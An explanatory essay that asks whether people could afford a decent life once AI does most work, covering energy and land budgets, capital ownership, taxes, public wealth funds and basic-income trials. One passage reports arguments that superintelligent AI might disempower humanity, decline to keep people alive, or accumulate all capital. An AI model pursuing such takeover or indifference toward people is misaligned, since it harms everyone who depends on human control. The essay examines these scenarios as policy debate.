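Five kilowatts of continuous power per person is a little more than the average European uses for everything, including industry and transport. For 10 billion people that comes to 50 terawatts, compared with the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses now.

The 50 terawatts people would need is 0.03% of the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Generating it with the kind of solar farm in the Texas estimate would take about 5.7 million square kilometres, a bit over 60% of the Sahara.

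Building that much is the harder part. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. If panels last 30 years, keeping 50 terawatts running would take about 11 times that rate of production. That would be a big industry, but a plausible one. It could expand quickly because, as Shulman pointed out, the best panels already take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them.

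### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Extra heat warms the planet until it radiates as much as it takes in. Shulman regards this warming as the main physical limit on the size of an economy on Earth.

Fifty terawatts is far below the limit. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3°C. Fifty terawatts of new heat, spread over the Earth's surface, is 0.1 watts per square metre, which at the same ratio would cause less than 0.1°C of warming.

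A machine economy could quickly reach the limit on waste heat. If governments agreed to allow half a degree of warming from it, nuclear or fusion plants could supply about 330 terawatts, some 17 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level in about four years if it doubled every year, or in more than 90 years if it grew by 3.1% a year.

Solar power could grow further before its heat became a problem, because the ground or sea beneath the panels would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Shulman estimated that collecting 5% to 10% of incoming sunlight would give every person about a million watts. Five kilowatts is half a percent of that. Supplying the full million watts per person would mean covering about a quarter of the Earth's surface, even with panels that turned 40% of the light reaching them into power. Most of that area would have to be ocean.

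The human share is small at that point, but it may still be contested, because machines could use the same power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers became that efficient, and today's are far from it, five kilowatts would run 250 AI workers around the clock. If each earned one cent an hour after costs other than power, together they would bring in $21,900 a year. Their owner could then outbid a person who spent the whole $20,000 on those five kilowatts.

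Moving the machines off the planet would relieve the pressure. Shulman put the sunlight and cooling capacity in the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times the Earth's, and computers work well enough in orbit. People do not have that choice, at least not soon. Whether machine owners would leave in time depends on whether launching their equipment is cheaper than outbidding their neighbours, and early on outbidding them would probably be cheaper.

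Shulman is not worried about poverty in this world, as long as people keep some political influence. Governments already redistribute a large share of output, so if they kept doing so while output rose a hundredfold, citizens would be far richer than now. Shulman also suggested that states might receive heat quotas in proportion to their human population, which would give people something to sell to the machines' owners.

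### Land and food

Land is the tightest of the three budgets, because economic growth does not create more of it. Farms already cover roughly 48 million square kilometres, about 45% of the land that isn't ice or desert. The table shows what 10 billion people would need.

| Use | Million km² | Square metres per person |
|---|---|---|
| Food, with today's diets and yields | 59 | 5,900 |
| Food, without animal products | 12 | 1,200 |
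| Solar farms for 50 terawatts | 5.7 | 570 |
| Homes, streets and parks at London's density | 1.8 | 180 |

Homes need little land. Everyone on Earth could live at London's density in an area the size of Libya. Food needs much more land, mostly for meat and milk. Livestock and their feed take up about three-quarters of farmland but supply less than a fifth of the world's calories.

Feeding 10 billion people on today's diets would require either new farmland about the size of Canada or a 22% rise in yields. Grain yields have roughly tripled since 1961, so that rise looks achievable. But if land became valuable enough for other uses, the cheapest way to free some would be for people to eat less meat. Whether a life without beef is still decent is a matter of judgement, and people who couldn't afford beef would have no say in it.

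Technology could loosen this limit more than any other. The Finnish company Solar Foods makes a protein powder from microbes that live on hydrogen and air. If factories could turn electricity into a full diet at 10% efficiency, feeding one person would take about 1.2 kilowatts, which would need 140 square metres of solar farm instead of 5,900 square metres of fields. Nobody has yet shown that people would want to eat this way, or that it would be cheap.

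### Could charity cover it?

L Rudolf L, who writes about AI and society, calculated how rich the world would have to become for small donations from the rich to be enough for everyone. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before that 1% came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would be a roughly 70,000-fold increase in what the money buys for human needs.

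A gift of $500,000 per person would provide about as much as the basket, since at a 4% return it pays $20,000 a year. Giving this to everyone would cost $4.1 quadrillion, or about 32 years of present world output. Wealth would take 16 years to double sixteen times if it doubled every year, 42 years if it grew 30% a year, and about 360 years if it grew 3.1% a year.

If everybody's income contributed, the yearly bill could be measured against total output. It falls to 1.3% of output after fewer than seven doublings of the economy, or 18 years at 30% growth. Relying on 1% of a few hundred fortunes takes more than twice as long as relying on about 1% of total output. In both cases the money eventually becomes trivial to the people paying it, but Rudolf is more concerned that they might have no reason to pay.

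### Would anyone pay a cost this small?

An online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that people would probably live comfortably even if superintelligent AI systems ran everything and people had no power. It says that the species humans are driving to extinction today tend to be expensive to save, because they are hard to monitor or get in the way of farming and building. Animals in factory farms suffer because they are useful. A mature AI civilisation would have no use for people and so no motive to exploit them, and supporting them would take almost none of its resources. On this view, AI systems would need to care about people only slightly to keep them comfortable.

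The record on species is less reassuring. In 2012 Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that protecting and managing the most important land sites for wildlife would cost about $76 billion a year. That is 0.06% of this year's world output, and governments have not come close to paying it, even though people generally like wildlife.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that an AI might not keep people alive even if it easily could. Keeping 8 billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts per body. That is little for an AI that could harvest stars, but the AI would still need a reason to provide it, just as most people never put out the small amount of sugar that would feed the nearest anthill. Sparing the Earth might also be a larger sacrifice than the energy figure suggests, because an AI in a hurry to expand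 would lose time by leaving the planet's matter and oceans alone.

Another essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at less than one part in 2 billion. It compares asking superintelligences for that light to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune, which he would refuse. The comparison is a little loose, because millions of people would like $77 from Arnault, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives critics much the same answer.

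That author also concedes that the argument fails if AI systems don't care about people at all, and that the cheapest way to preserve humanity may not preserve anyone now alive. An AI minimizing its spending could store human genetic data and rebuild a society later, when it was convenient.

Arnault pays far more than $77 to strangers every year through taxes. The people who benefit don't depend on his generosity, because they have a legal claim that the state enforces. Who benefits from a country's oil money also depends on such claims. Shulman contrasted Norway and Alaska, which spread it fairly widely, with countries where a small elite takes most of it. In a very rich world, what people can count on would depend much more on enforceable claims than on total wealth.

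### Where there might not be enough

All of this depends on growth. At 3.1% a year, the bill would not fall to 13% of output until a child born in 2026 was 75, and a rapid loss of jobs could come long before that. Countries would then have to cover only part of the basket, or cover it only for people with no other means of support, which costs far less than paying everyone. The worst case for this budget would be an AI boom that raised profits but barely raised growth, since wages could disappear while total output stayed close to today's.

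Growth could also occur outside the countries that need it most. The Korea Times reported the IMF's estimate that 32 countries, down from 54 in April, account for 95% of world growth. The United States and China make up more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The IMF expects output per head in low-income developing countries to grow by 3.0% in 2031. At that rate, a country now producing $3,000 a head would need 64 years to produce $20,000 a head, with nothing left over for investment. Its people could have the basket sooner only if richer countries paid for it, and people in one country rarely have an enforceable claim on another's taxes.

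Even rich places can run short of particular things. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, or 125 square metres each, while Canada and Australia have roughly 300,000 square metres or more per person. Solar farms supplying five kilowatts to each Singaporean would cover more than four times the country's area, and growing food would take additional land. Singapore manages today by selling services to other countries and buying fuel and rice with the proceeds. If AI systems elsewhere provided the same services for less, Singaporeans would have to pay for imports out of what they own.

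## Could people live on what they own?

People who own enough can live decently without a wage or anyone's generosity. If machines did nearly all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income, so even a modest holding might pay for a good life.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, explains why robots that can do any job could raise capital's share of income far above its historical level. Capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, has historically earned 20% to 40% of income in rich countries. Adding more of it has not raised that share much, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As hammers multiply, hands become relatively scarce, so wages rise and the return on hammers falls. Robots that can do any job would not need workers, so they would stay useful as they multiplied, and their owners' share of income would climb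 towards 100%.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that capital's rising share of income need not reach 100%. He thinks it could settle at 50%, 60% or 70%, leaving wages with a large role. Fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, and owners have to pay for replacements before they can spend anything on themselves. If a chip earns 40% of its price in a year but loses 30% of its value, its owner has only 10% of the price to live on.

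The wealth a person would need depends on that return and on whether they want to keep pace with the economy. The table shows the wealth needed to pay for a $20,000 decent-life basket.

| Yearly return after replacing machines | Wealth needed if the person spends the whole return | Wealth needed if they reinvest four-fifths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $200,000 | $1 million |
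| 30% | $67,000 | $333,000 |

Someone with $67,000 earning a 30% return could live on that income at first. But if other owners reinvested four-fifths of their returns, the economy would grow by 24% a year, and after ten years this person's share of it would have fallen to about an eighth of its original size. By then, the rent on anything in fixed supply could be far more than they could afford.

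### Who owns capital now

Most people own too little to live on. The median American family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's household survey, and much of that was its home. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. They put the US Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

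Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house a poor way to invest in automation, because it is of no use to robot factories and most of its price reflects the building and the neighbours rather than the land. They note that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture. But even a house that never gains value shelters its owner, who then doesn't have to bid against richer people for housing.

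The fastest-growing firms are often private, and only founders, early staff and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic, for example, did not sell shares to the public until November 2026, when investors already valued it at over $1 trillion. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon and Google held stakes worth over $300 billion, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that about 825 million shares were on offer, which would be worth $68 billion at that price. It also reported that the venture firm Menlo Ventures had turned about $1 billion into more than $14 billion. Ordinary investors got a little of this growth if they held an index fund, which buys shares in every large listed company, including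 Amazon and Google.

People who owned nothing when wages disappeared would have no way to start saving. Trammell and Patel expect children's wealth to depend almost entirely on how much their parents had and passed on. A family that spent its capital could hardly ever recover.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Even people who start out rich may fall behind. Before the Industrial Revolution, small landowning classes held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries they had declined to a minor role, often without any violence. Millidge gives five reasons for expecting the same to happen to humanity in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at the start and the law protects property.

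Capital changes form over time. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little soon overtook the landowners in wealth. AI may create kinds of capital that hardly exist today, and owning the old kinds may not help people acquire them.

Millidge doubts that anyone can in practice buy a share of all new businesses, though in principle aristocrats could have sold their land to do so. Most growth comes from new firms in a few sectors, and many of those firms fund their growth from their own profits and sell few shares to outsiders.

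Investors also can't tell how much a new business will earn, so they can't capture all of its gains. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field yielded and could charge the tenant almost the entire surplus. But the landlord couldn't predict what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept whatever it earned beyond the rent and other costs. Independent AI agents could build up their own capital in the same way.

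Fast growth then compounds the losses, because each wave of newcomers takes a slice from everyone who came before.

Finally, owners may have little say over their companies. Managers know far more about their firm than investors who hold shares in hundreds of firms. At Anthropic, a single share held by Founder LLC will carry 50.1% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, while Amazon's shares in the company carry no votes.

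The history fits Millidge's argument about relative power better than it fits a forecast of ruin. The historian W. D. Rubinstein estimated that until about 1880, a century after the first factories, more than half of Britain's richest people were still landowners. Farm rents then fell by about a quarter in 20 years, largely because railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, which in effect gave Britain more farmland. Imports could not replace land in central London, and families that owned large estates there are still among the richest in the country.

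The AI industry may also be harder for newcomers to enter than the cotton industry was. An early industrialist could start with one small mill, whereas Anthropic had to sell large stakes to established companies to pay for its computing. Those sales gave owners of existing capital a share of the growth.

### How fast a leak dilutes owners

If newcomers took 1% of existing owners' share in every round of growth, that share would halve in about 69 rounds. If they took 10%, it would halve in about seven. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half the value in today's economy, so their share could shrink much faster.

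The effect on owners depends heavily on what the newcomers take a percentage of. In the table, they take part of the new wealth but none of the existing wealth, and each round lasts as long as the economy takes to double. Half of all wealth is new by the end of a round, so a 10% leak lowers the owners' share by only 5%.

| New wealth that goes to newcomers | Doublings until the owners' share halves | Owners' share after ten doublings | Owners' wealth after ten doublings (start = 1) |
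|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 95% | 970 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 60% | 610 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.6% | 58 |
| 74% | 1.5 | 1% | 10 |

A 1% leak of this kind is harmless, since 138 doublings would make the economy more than 10^41 times larger. But with leaks as big as Millidge suggests, the original owners would lose most of the economy within a few doublings.

The table assumes that owners reinvest everything, but people who live on their capital have to spend some of it. As with the two states, if people spent a fifth of a 30% return while AI-run firms spent nothing, their wealth would halve relative to the firms' in about 15 years, even without any leak.

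AI systems can own capital only if the law allows it or is not enforced. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Trammell and Patel for assuming that people will remain the main owners and that property rights will last indefinitely. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with all of it, because the AIs set to seek the best returns would earn them. A ban on AI ownership would keep capital in human hands, but founders and large investors could still dilute everyone else's share.

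### A small share of a huge economy

Owners can lose almost all of their share of the economy and still get richer. In the last row of the table, they own only 1% of an economy that has grown about 1,000-fold, so their wealth has grown tenfold. They could buy ten times as many clothes, machines and AI services, and more if automation made these cheaper. Millidge also expects people to live much better during the transition than they do now.

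If land keeps its share of income, its price rises 1,000-fold along with the economy, so people with ten times the wealth could buy only a hundredth as much land as before. The secure income of the household in the earlier example would rise from $30,000 to $300,000, but the cost of the fixed resources that make up half its basket would rise from $10,000 to $10 million. If other prices stayed the same, the household could afford its basket only if fixed resources had made up less than about 1.4% of the original cost.

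Land's share of income might fall instead. Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together earn roughly 5% of world income, far less than in the distant past, and they see few signs of a rebound. But they expect the share to approach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

| Land's share of income | Price of land after 1,000-fold growth | Land that ten times the wealth can buy |
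|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1,000 times higher | A hundredth as much |
| Falls to a tenth | 100 times higher | A tenth as much |
| Falls to a hundredth | 10 times higher | The same as before |

Owning land would protect people, as it did in the first example. Shares alone would protect them less, even if the shares did better than most.

### How everyone could get a stake

Universal basic capital would give a stake to people who own little or nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys several versions. In one, the law requires large firms to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which issues equal "supershares" to everybody. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood call the general approach "predistribution", because people get ownership before the gains arrive.

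A stake grows with the capital behind it, but governments would have to keep raising a fixed cash payment while owners lobbied them not to. Growiec and colleagues argue that in a fully automated economy the distribution of capital would determine the distribution of income, so giving people capital addresses the cause of inequality.

They also argue that nobody should be able to sell a stake or collect other people's, since the policy would otherwise stop working. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many people sold theirs for a few dollars. Trammell and Patel suggest a limit on how fast people may spend their assets, for the same reason. But someone who can't sell or borrow against a stake can't use it in an emergency, or to pay for an upgrade that might have let them earn a living.

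A fund that holds only the makers of AI models could miss much of the growth. In Growiec and colleagues' model, AI software can be copied onto any available hardware, so software's share of income eventually falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of computers and robots. A public fund would be safer if it also held chips, data centres, power plants and some land.

New firms are the hardest part of the design. A one-off levy on today's companies gives the public nothing from companies founded later. If a fund starts with half of all capital and each round of new firms dilutes its share by 10%, it holds about a quarter after seven rounds and less than a tenth after 16. A fund that received 10% of every firm, including new ones, would keep its 10% share indefinitely. Sweden's unions proposed a recurring levy of this type in the 1970s, under which profitable companies would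 have issued new shares to worker-controlled funds every year. Parliament passed only a much weaker version, which lasted from 1984 to 1991.

Trammell and Patel propose making it easier for growing firms to go public, or harder for them to stay private, so that small investors could buy in earlier. They would also let banks invest more freely on behalf of small savers.

Compulsory share transfers could drive companies abroad. As one remedy, Growiec and colleagues describe basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes. Capital taxes could also pay for a fund that would buy shares on the market.

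### Laws and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The United States already has a law of this kind, on a small scale. Under the tax act of July 2025, the government deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American share indexes, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. At a 7% return, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years. At 30%, it would reach $112,000, which would pay $5,600 a year at a 5% withdrawal rate. People born before 2025 don't get the deposit, and recipients can sell their holdings once they are adults.

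The government has also bought into companies directly. It took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and by December 2026 officials were discussing a stake in Nvidia but had not formally approached the company, according to The Capitalist's *Analyst*. President Trump took an interest in public stakes in AI companies in June, but no legal mechanism existed for giving them to citizens (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A stake that belongs to the Treasury adds nothing to household slack unless a law entitles people to the income.

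Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious bill that month, a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout from the fund would give every American more than $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list, would vote the shares and could block company decisions. Broadband Breakfast reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts, so younger firms with lower receipts would initially be outside the fund.

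Sam Altman has proposed that six companies each give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, object that the government would spend this fund down. If the shares gained 10% a year, selling a tenth of the original shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or roughly $410 per American per year, after which the fund would be empty. A permanent fund that paid out 5% a year would start at $118 per person and take about 21 years to pay out the same total.

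OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposes a "Public Wealth Fund". It would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in the wider economy as well as AI companies (The Decoder).

Anthropic set up its own fund in October. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company is committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and its board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If those steps compound, a tenfold rise would let the fund reach 15%. The company says it might make "direct distributions to specific populations", but it owns the fund outright and nobody has a legal claim to a payment. In the same week, Elon Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX,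 according to Mint's *Safety net cue*.

The next table compares these plans with Norway's public fund, built largely on oil money, assuming each pays out 5% a year to everyone in its country.

| Fund | Size | Yearly payment per person | Share of a $20,000 basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | About $70 billion | $10 | 0.05% |
| Altman's proposal | $800 billion | $118 | 0.6% |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,030 | 5% |
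| Norway's fund | $2.2 trillion | $19,600 | 98% |

Norway limits itself to spending roughly 3% of its wealth fund a year. That would be about $11,800 for each of its roughly 5.6 million people, but the money goes into the state budget. Sanders's fund would raise the slack of the worker in the first example, who has only $12,000 in benefits after losing a job, from 0.6 to 0.65. The fund would have to become about 19 times more valuable to pay for the whole basket.

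Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A public stake in the companies could provide that insurance, since voters who relied on AI dividends would lose money from any rule that cut AI profits.

Countries without large AI companies have less to claim. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes that Britain charge properly for the grid connections, public data and public investment that AI companies use, and save the proceeds in a permanent fund. Lowyat's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, ordered a study of an AI wealth fund in November 2026 without settling who would pay for the fund. A levy based on sales would give Malaysians shares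 in foreign companies, if those companies valued the Malaysian market enough to pay.

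## Could taxes and cash payments support people?

People who own too little to live on would need an income from someone else, and a government can provide one only if it has something to tax. Giving every American the $20,000 decent-life basket would cost about $6.8 trillion a year. The federal government raised a little over $5 trillion in 2025, mostly from taxes on people's pay.

### Why taxes on wages would fail

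Taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the American research institute RAND. The best-paid tenth of earners pay 76% of individual income tax, and RAND expects AI to reach their work before lower-paid jobs. Displacing even a tenth of high earners would hit the budget about as hard as a recession, and spending on unemployment benefits would rise.

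The damage also depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on what AI firms charge. Suppose a law firm replaces a $200,000 lawyer with AI. If the AI's maker has no competitors and charges $150,000, the government can tax its large profit. If competition pushes the price down to $5,000, most of the saving may reach the law firm's clients as lower fees, and clients don't declare lower fees as income.

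Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that the most a government can raise by taxing wages, as a share of output, falls towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. In the earlier land-and-labour example, workers received 8.8 of a total output of 12,589, so a 100% tax on their wages would raise 0.07% of output.

### Where the income would go instead

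Growiec and colleagues work out who would receive the income as automation advances. In their framework, production combines physical capital (buildings, tools, robots and computer chips) with cognition, the thinking that directs it, which either people or AI software can supply. Neither capital nor cognition is much use without the other, so if cognition grows faster than capital, the shortage of capital limits production and its owners receive a larger share of the income.

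They describe three stages. While AI is only a tool, production still needs people, and workers and owners of capital split income much as they do now. Once AI can do some essential tasks alone, workers move to the tasks that remain. Output rises a lot, but people are still the bottleneck and earn accordingly. In the last stage, AI can do every essential task. Because software is easy to copy, chips and robots become the slowest-growing input, and their owners' share of income climbs towards 100%.

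A simple version of their formula shows how far the split could move. If capital (*K*) and cognition (*S*) start out equally important and are poor substitutes for each other, capital's share of income can be written as *S* ÷ (*K* + *S*). With one unit of each, the share is 50%. If cognition then grows 1,000-fold and capital only tenfold, capital's share rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or 99%.

People may be worse off in the middle stage than this suggests. Growiec and colleagues describe long-run incomes and assume that investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh found that if automation outran investment, wages could collapse while almost a tenth of tasks were still reserved for people.

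### Which taxes would still raise money

Growiec and colleagues rate each tax by whether it would make incomes more equal in the long run if the government shared the proceeds equally. Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes raise money while doing the least damage to investment and work.

| Tax on | Effect on income inequality (Growiec and colleagues) | When to use it (Korinek and Lockwood) |
|---|---|---|
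| People's spending | Lowers it somewhat | Main tax once wages lose their importance |
| AI use, charged by the token | None in the long run | Same period, on households' use only |
| Chips and robots | Lowers it | Once AI systems absorb much of what the economy makes |
| Land and energy | Lowers it somewhat | Land rents at every stage |

Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing spending because a constant rate does not discourage saving. At a 30% return, a person can spend $100 now or $130 next year. A 25% sales tax reduces those purchases to $80 worth of goods now or $104 worth next year, so saving still returns 30%. But the same tax would raise the cost of the $20,000 basket to $25,000, and a cash payment would have to grow by $5,000 to cover it unless the government exempted necessities. People who reinvest nearly everything would also pay little tax for a long time.

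Growiec and colleagues would rather tax the owners of chips and robots directly. They leave out how investors would react. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax would slow investment while people are still the main consumers. The tax looks better if investors would build almost as much anyway and worse if they would build abroad instead, and Growiec and colleagues agree that countries would probably have to coordinate.

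An annual wealth tax would fall on the same owners. Growiec and colleagues discuss it alongside capital taxes and do not rate it separately. The share of the owners' return it takes depends on how high that return is. A 2% annual tax takes half of a 4% return but a fifteenth of a 30% return.

One advantage of taxing energy is that electricity meters already measure its use. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income today, and more efficient chips would shrink the tax base further.

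AI companies bill their customers by the token, a small unit of text or data. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez argue for a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, which governments could enforce through existing systems for monitoring computing. Growiec and colleagues accept that it would reduce inequality at first, because a few firms own most AI, but expect the revenue to become insignificant as software gets cheap. However, they count software and chips separately, while a customer's bill covers both. A tax on the whole bill would also reach some of the income from chips, so its revenue might shrink less than they predict. It would not reach factory robots that run their own software, because no tokens are sold.

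The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the number of chips and robots, selling permits to build them, and giving the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues think this would work much like a tax on capital but be harder to dodge, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment* (2026) describes tax options that don't single out any technology, so governments could adopt them without deciding what counts as a robot. They include a federal value-added tax, a corporate tax that rises with profit per employee, and taxing long-term capital gains at the same rates as wages.

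### When machines absorb most of the output

Taxes on people's spending fail if AI systems use most of what the economy makes to build more AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AI capital as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Someone with that discount rate values $100 now the same as $104 next year.

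Suppose AI capital worth $50,000 per person earns 30% a year, and its owners reinvest what is left after tax. A 4% annual tax on the capital would fund a payment of $2,000 per person in the first year and $20,000 after ten years. A 20% tax would fund $10,000 in the first year and $20,000 after about seven years, but after about twelve years it would fund less than the 4% tax. People with no other income could not wait years for the payments to grow, so a government that had to cover the basket from the start would need a higher rate at first.

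Taxes can also change what firms do. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each save money by replacing staff, while other firms bear most of the resulting loss in sales. They all automate more than is good even for their combined profits. In the model, a basic income does not fix this, because it leaves the saving from each replaced worker unchanged. Retraining and giving workers shares help somewhat, but only a tax on automation solves it. The problem would be smaller if, as Imas thinks, firms could keep selling to owners and to each other. Korinek and Lockwood deliberately set aside the use of taxes to change firms' behavior, so their advice to delay taxing robots concerns only revenue.

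### Who should get the money, and in what form?

Most of these ratings measure inequality, which is a poor guide to slack. A country can become more equal because its rich lose money, while its poor households can afford no more of the basket than before.

Jacobs and Imas (2026) use broader criteria in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. They evaluate eleven policies by whether each gives people agency and democratic power, protects their welfare and resilience, holds up across different scenarios, and is feasible. In a Google DeepMind paper with the same title, researchers used an automated method with several agents to assess 24 measures across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. The researchers favour a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as the choice governments would be least likely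 to regret.

A negative income tax pays people who earn little and shrinks as their earnings rise. With a guarantee of $20,000 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $20,000 and someone earning $20,000 gets $10,000. Payments stop at $40,000, and above that people pay 50 cents in tax on each additional dollar. A universal basic income of $20,000 with a flat 50% tax on earnings would leave each person with the same income as this negative income tax.

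This is why a negative income tax holds up across scenarios. It would cost far less than $6.8 trillion while most people worked, and would automatically grow into a basic income if wages vanished. But the high earners who funded it would lose their wages at the same time, so the payments would need another source of funding unless the tax also covered income from capital.

Growiec and colleagues would go further and give people capital. Korinek and Lockwood also favour spreading ownership early, as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. The Google DeepMind researchers start with a measure that an existing tax office could run, which matters if jobs disappear before any public fund has time to grow. Google would have to pay many of the taxes on AI and capital, which is a reason to check the researchers' ranking against work from outside the industry.

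Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar sequence, expanding unemployment insurance first and turning to basic income, public funds or shared equity only if job losses became unprecedented. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 tabletop games in which former officials, business leaders and others worked through AI crises. It recommends approving emergency payments in advance, so that they start automatically when job losses pass a set level.

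A government might be able to afford a modest payment before AI becomes very powerful. The first version of *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) assumed that no new jobs appeared. It estimated that if the state took 15% of the profits from AI, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to pay for a basic income worth 11% of national output. If the state took 33%, about three times would be enough. In the United States, 11% of output is roughly $10,000 a person, or half the basket.

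### What the basic-income trials found

The non-profit OpenResearch, funded partly by Sam Altman, ran a three-year trial from 2020 to 2023. It recruited 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month and the other 2,000, the comparison group, $50 a month.

Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year and made them 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

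| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 hours a week less |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 adults living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No reduction found |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six days more in the second year |

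The Finnish result is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people during the trial. Growiec and colleagues conclude from the research that basic income has had limited effects on work and has improved well-being. The economist Nancy Folbre, interviewed in Polychroniou's *Backing for UBI Is Growing*, gives a similar account of smaller American trials that paid $500 to $1,000 a month, and reports significant health benefits, especially for children. The Texas and Illinois trial casts doubt on whether such benefits always last.

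These trials mostly test whether people who can work would stop if they received cash. In a world without wages, people would need to know whether a payment still covered the basket when everyone depended on it, which these trials cannot test. A payment of $1,000 a month covers 60% of the basket, so recipients still needed a wage and could usually get one. They also knew that the payments would stop after three years. A thousand people spread over two states are too few to push up rents, but if every tenant in a city received a payment, part of the money could end up with landlords. The money for the trials also came from donors rather than taxpayers.

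Payments to whole communities come closer. Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, but it did increase part-time work. However, the dividend usually covers no more than a tenth of the basket, and Alaskans can still find jobs.

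Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran a small trial in Bangladesh with Rohingya refugees, who had almost no access to paid work. Over eight weeks, the researchers gave some refugees simple paid jobs and others the same money without work. The jobs improved mental well-being considerably more than the cash alone. About two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a while without pay.

Refugees in camps lack many things besides work, so this may not apply to comfortable people with free time. It does suggest that cash could cover the basket and still leave some people badly off. Korinek and Lockwood cite research on whether governments should therefore pay people only if they work. According to that research, they should do so only if work benefits people in ways they overlook when deciding whether to work.

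### What should a payment be tied to?

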